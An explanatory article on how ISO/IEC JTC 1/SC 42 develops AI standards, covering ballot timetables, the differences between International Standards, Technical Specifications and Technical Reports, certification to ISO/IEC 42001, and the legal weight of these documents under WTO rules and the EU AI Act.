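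A project that enters the enquiry stage on the last permitted day can exceed the six-month limit by about two weeks, because the vote takes 12 weeks and the secretariat then has up to 16 weeks to prepare the final text. A committee that expects many comments should therefore start the enquiry earlier or plan to ask for the extension.

The other changes to the timetable are smaller. A chair can now shorten the NP ballot from 12 weeks to eight without a committee resolution, after consulting the committee manager, the central office and the proposer. The ballot must last either eight or 12 weeks. Preliminary items now expire after 24 months, and committees have until April 2027 to make existing ones comply. Every project must also belong to a working group, which should make it easier to see who is responsible for a draft.

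### Adopting documents from outside

The Directives also contain a new process for turning another organisation's existing document into an International Standard. It replaces the "fast-track" procedure and JTC 1's own process for publicly available specifications. For example, an industry consortium that had already published a specification for documenting AI models could use the new process instead of starting again with a working draft.

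A P-member, the committee's secretariat or a liaison organisation with the right to propose new work can put the document forward, with the consent of the organisation that published it. An organisation can also apply to become a "Recognized Submitter", which allows it to submit documents itself. Approval requires a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting in an eight-week ballot, and the status lasts two years at first.

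Either way, the committee holds a four-week ballot on whether to begin, which again requires a two-thirds majority. The document then goes to the normal 12-week enquiry vote and must pass the same two tests. If it passes and needs no immediate changes, it goes straight to publication. The ballots and publication could take as little as 22 weeks, not counting the preparation between them.

This speed leaves countries little chance to change the text. If their comments show that it needs immediate technical changes, the adoption ends unless the proposer chose at the start to move the document into the regular process instead. Many countries will have to choose between accepting a flawed document and having no standard for some time. The process gives the most influence to whoever wrote the original, which in AI could well be a group of large companies. The two-thirds vote at the start is the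 committee's best protection, and P-members should treat it as a decision on the content rather than a formality.

### Is the process too slow for AI?

The complaint that standards cannot keep up with AI has some basis. An IEC standard takes nearly 33 months on average, so one on AI will often describe technology that has changed by the time it is published. SC 42 published its standard on AI concepts and terminology in 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. In its 2024 business plan, the committee listed amendments for generative AI among its new work and called keeping up with innovation "crucial".

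But cutting four weeks from the NP ballot does little to speed up a project, because most of the time goes on writing the text and settling disagreements. Volunteers who have other jobs do most of this work. With the default periods, comments on one CD and the enquiry vote take 20 weeks, or about 13% of the 36 months. If the chair shortened the NP ballot and skipped the CD, and the enquiry draft passed without technical changes, the ballots and publication would take 26 weeks.

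The committee's growing workload adds to the problem. The ISO/IEC *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan 2022* reported 29 active projects and listed training new editors and the quality of a growing number of documents as challenges. Two years later there were 44 projects. More editors would probably help more than shorter ballots, but changing the Directives cannot supply them.

One reason to take time is that a standard is of little use if important countries or industries reject it. Under the Directives, work should progress quickly, but there must be enough time before the approval stage to resolve significant technical disagreements. National Bodies also need time to consult at home, so the Directives discourage delegates from raising substantial new points at meetings, where other countries have no chance to consult anyone. A faster process would favour countries and companies that already have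 experts taking part.

Speed matters more for some standards than for others. ISO/IEC 42006 covers auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the length of audits, little of which depends on which AI models are in use. A test method for a particular type of model, however, could be out of date before the final vote. For subjects like this, a committee would do better to publish a Technical Specification first or leave the details out of the standard. Even after publication, a standard may have to wait for regional adoption. Europe has its own adoption procedure, so CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026) was open for comment from August to October 2026, more than a year after the international text appeared.

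The 36-month limit is a better way to speed up the process than shorter ballots, because it pushes committees to draft faster, and drafting takes most of the time. But the limit doesn't count time spent as a preliminary item, so a committee can prepare a draft for up to two years before the 36 months begin. If it used those two years, the extension and the maximum periods for the remaining steps, a standard could still take more than six and a half years.

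SC 42 added 23 projects in the year to September 2024. Apart from any preliminary items, those that have not reached the approval stage will hit the time limit between late 2026 and September 2027, unless they get an extension.

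## International Standards, Technical Specifications and Technical Reports on AI

About half of the documents that SC 42 has published are International Standards. The others are Technical Specifications (TS) and Technical Reports (TR), which have the same "ISO/IEC" prefix but need the approval of fewer countries. A Technical Report cannot contain requirements, so a regulator or buyer who wants to rely on an ISO/IEC document should check its type first.

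### What each type may contain

These document types differ mainly in whether they may contain normative text, which a user must follow to claim conformity. Drafters normally mark a requirement with "shall", a recommendation with "should" and a permission with "may". International Standards and Technical Specifications can contain all three.

A committee chooses a Technical Specification when the subject is still developing, or when it has failed to get a draft approved as an International Standard. The ISO/IEC Directives allow competing Technical Specifications with different technical solutions if they do not conflict with an existing International Standard. SC 42 could therefore publish two methods for testing the same kind of model and let users find out which works better.

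A Technical Report cannot contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. Committees use it for surveys, descriptions of the state of the art and the reasoning behind a related standard. Countries that disagree about values can still agree on a report that lists the issues. TR 24368, for example, gives an overview of ethical and societal concerns about AI without advocating any particular set of values, according to the scope published in *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* by the online shop iTeh Standards.

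The Directives also provide for a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which meets an urgent market need. A PAS can be a forerunner of an International Standard or an existing document from an outside organisation, and it may contain requirements. It lapses after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another type of document.

| | International Standard | Technical Specification | Publicly Available Specification | Technical Report |
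|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical reason | Agreed rules for general use | Subject still developing, or a draft standard that failed | Urgent market need | Information or background |
| Requirements allowed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vote to start | Two-thirds of P-members voting | Two-thirds of P-members voting | Simple majority of P-members voting; for an outside document, the chair can open the final ballot | Simple majority of P-members voting |
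| Whose votes decide on the text | All National Bodies | P-members | P-members | P-members |
| Majority needed | Two-thirds of P-member votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Two-thirds of P-members voting | Simple majority of P-members voting | Simple majority of P-members voting |
| Length of ballot | 12 weeks, often followed by 6 more | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |

### A vote of 15 to 10

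If 15 P-members vote for a draft about bias in AI systems and 10 vote against it, the draft has enough support to become a Technical Report, which needs 13 of the 25 votes, but not a Technical Specification, which needs 17.

The 15 countries would, however, have to remove every requirement and recommendation before publishing the text as a Report, and those may be the parts they wanted most. A PAS would suit them better, because it needs only 13 votes and can contain requirements. A committee with a bare majority and a plausible claim of urgency could use one to publish rules on AI that two-fifths of its voting members oppose. The six-year limit gives some protection against this, but AI changes a lot in six years.

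A vote against a Specification, too, counts only if it comes with technical comments. If three of the ten opponents sent none, 15 of the 22 counted votes (68%) would support the Specification, and it would pass. A vote against a Report counts if it comes with any justification.

Of these documents, countries outside the committee can vote only on the International Standard. SC 42 had 49 P-members and 26 O-members in September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). SC 42 is writing a Specification on red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, so those 26 O-members cannot help to defeat it as they could an International Standard.

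### SC 42's documents by type

In June 2026, ISO's catalogue contained 43 published documents from SC 42. The table shows how many there were of each type. The right-hand column includes new editions of existing documents but leaves out four amendments.

| Type | Published | In development |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | 22 | 19 |
| Technical Specification | 7 | 18 |
| Technical Report | 14 | 8 |
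| Publicly Available Specification | 0 | 0 |

These numbers have probably changed a little since then, because final drafts on AI system logging and human oversight had already reached the approval stage, but the trend towards Specifications is clear. The 18 Specifications in development cover red teaming, the risks of generative AI, and the reliability and resilience of AI systems. Much of SC 42's work on the safety of current AI will therefore not go to a vote of all countries unless the committee later converts it into International Standards.

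A document labelled "International Standard" may contain few requirements. According to the scopes that iTeh Standards reproduces, only three of the 22 International Standards are meant to specify requirements: ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 42006 and ISO/IEC 5259-3 (on managing data quality). Most of the others define terms, describe frameworks or give guidance, although some may contain individual requirements. For example, ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on risk management, and ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on impact assessment.

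### Certification against ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023 and is still in its first edition. It contains requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures that govern how an organisation develops, provides or uses AI. An organisation that meets these requirements can obtain a certificate.

Independent certification bodies, which have their own standard in ISO/IEC 42006, issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates after an audit. This is possible because both standards contain requirements that an auditor can check. Technical Reports contain no requirements, so they could not be used for certification in the same way.

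The certificate covers the organisation's management system. It does not show that a particular model is safe or free of bias, although customers may well think it does. SC 42 is also drafting ISO/IEC 42007, a framework for schemes that assess AI systems themselves, which was at the enquiry stage in June 2026.

### Bias and functional safety: from Report to Specification

At least three times, SC 42 has described a problem in a Report and then started a Specification on how to deal with it. TR 24368 covers ethical and societal concerns, and SC 42 is following it with TS 22443, which will give guidance on addressing them and had reached the approval stage by June 2026. TR 24027 (2021) describes ways to measure and assess bias at every stage of an AI system's life. SC 42 agreed in October 2021 to hold a ballot on a follow-up project, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), and published the resulting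 Specification, TS 12791, in October 2024. TR 24027 and TS 12791 are both current.

TS 12791 adds techniques for reducing unwanted bias, but it covers fewer systems, namely machine learning that sorts cases into categories (classification) or predicts a number (regression). Its scope describes how to treat bias and does not mention requirements or an acceptable level of bias. A Technical Specification may contain requirements, but that alone does not oblige a supplier to do anything. A buyer who wants to use TS 12791 in a contract should therefore look for clauses containing "shall" and set the acceptable level of bias separately.

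The change is clearer in functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control and protective systems working correctly. TR 5469, published in January 2024, describes the risks and available methods for three uses of AI and conventional technology:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a system that stops a robot when a person comes near
- conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment controlled by AI
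- AI as a tool for designing safety functions

Part 1 of the planned TS 22440 series covers the same uses, but DIN's project entry describes its content as requirements. These will cover matters such as processes, methods and system architectures, and engineers are to use them together with the existing functional safety standards. An engineer can already learn from TR 5469 what might go wrong when a neural network triggers an emergency stop. Part 1 would add requirements that the engineer could follow and an assessor could check. Part 2 will contain guidance and Part 3 examples.

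The series is not yet available for this purpose, as all three parts were still at the committee stage in June 2026. Comments on Part 3 closed on 11 April, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* (ISS, 2026). SC 42 plans a joint ballot with the IEC's functional safety subcommittee, SC 65A, and the European AI committee. For a second edition, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 mentions "potential migration to IS" (International Standard).

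A committee can also go directly from a Report to an International Standard. SC 42 did so on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series is a Report on existing methods, and Part 2 is an International Standard on using formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of a system. Citing "ISO/IEC 24029" without the part number leaves it unclear whether the document can contain requirements.

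### Converting a Specification, and rescuing a standard

TS 4213, on measuring how well machine learning models classify, is becoming an International Standard. ISO lists a draft, ISO/IEC DIS 4213, that will replace the 2022 Specification. The draft adds regression, clustering (finding groups in data) and recommendation. ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 4213* (2026) gives its registration date as 29 May, and DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 4213* (2026) lists it as a July edition. If the 12-week vote began in July, it ended by late October. SC 42 is also revising TS 25058, on evaluating the quality of AI systems, to make it an International Standard.

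Under the current rules, two-thirds of the P-members voting must agree to convert a Specification. The committee then calls for experts, and the text goes through the normal stages, including the vote of all National Bodies, even though it was already approved as a Specification. Starting from an agreed text should still save some drafting.

A committee can also publish a blocked standard as a Technical Specification. If the enquiry vote fails, the revised text can go straight to the eight-week ballot.

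Publishing a failed draft standard as a Technical Specification works well when the opposition comes from outside the committee. Nine countries outside the committee can defeat a draft standard even if all 26 P-members that vote are in favour, but the same text would pass unanimously as a Specification because the nine have no vote on it. If the draft lacked the support of two-thirds of the P-members, switching to a Specification alone would not help, because a Specification needs the same two-thirds. Some opponents would have to change their votes, either because the committee had revised the text or because they could accept it as a provisional document.

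The nine countries might object, with some justification, that the committee had bypassed their votes. But they would still have kept the text from becoming an International Standard, and they would get another vote if the committee tried to convert it into one.

### Stability dates

On 1 May 2027, ISO and the IEC will change how committees review published documents. According to ISO, "stability dates" will replace the current systematic review. A committee expects to leave a document unchanged until its stability date, which falls at the end of a calendar year. Before that date, the committee consults the National Bodies and decides whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the document.

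The review date for the first edition of an International Standard, Technical Specification or Technical Report can be no more than five years away. If that limit runs from publication, SC 42 must review ISO/IEC 42001 by the end of 2028. Each time a document is confirmed, its new review date can be up to 12 years ahead, and it can be confirmed any number of times.

Long stability periods suit users who have to build products or train auditors around a text. For AI, 12 years is far too long for most test methods, and SC 42 would do better to set shorter periods for anything tied to a particular kind of model. It can still start a revision before the stability date, but a distant date is not evidence that the content is current.

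### Legal and commercial weight

All four types are voluntary, but International Standards also have a role in trade law. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. A government that follows one is also in a stronger position if another country challenges its rules as an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

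The WTO's committee on the agreement has adopted six principles for judging whether a standard is international, including openness, transparency and consensus. A government might argue that a Technical Specification also qualifies as an international standard under these principles. A Technical Report has a much weaker claim, since it contains no rules for a regulation to adopt. The agreement covers products rather than services, so its application to AI that a company offers only online is less clear.

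Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, authorities must presume that a high-risk AI system that conforms to a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a European standard adopted by a European standards body at the European Commission's request. The presumption applies only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Conforming to an ISO/IEC document does not by itself give this presumption.

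CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a separate committee from SC 42, prepares the European standards on AI and publishes a regular bulletin for people who want to take part, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). It can adopt ISO/IEC texts, and ISO/IEC 42006 is now going through European adoption. But adopting a standard without a reference in the Official Journal is not enough to show that a system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may find compliance easier because it already has procedures and records, but it still has to show that its system meets those requirements.

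A Technical Specification cannot be a harmonised standard, even if European countries help to write it. The TS 22440 series would therefore have to become a full European standard before it could give manufacturers a presumption of conformity.

### Citing a Technical Report as a requirement

Not every document with an ISO/IEC number sets requirements, though people often assume so and catalogues encourage the mistake. TR 5469 is a Technical Report, not an International Standard, and contains no requirements. Yet its shop entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), has a heading "Key topics and technical requirements" and gives the document's stage as "International Standard published".

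A contract that demands "compliance with ISO/IEC TR 24027" has the same problem, because the report contains no requirements for the supplier to meet or the buyer to enforce. The buyer should instead write a requirement into the contract, such as a maximum difference in error rates between men and women, and use TR 24027 to help choose how to measure it.

A Report can still matter in a dispute. If a manufacturer ignored a risk that TR 5469 describes, an injured worker's lawyer could use the Report as evidence that engineers knew about the risk. The manufacturer's duty would come from safety or liability law, and the Report would help show what a careful engineer should have considered.
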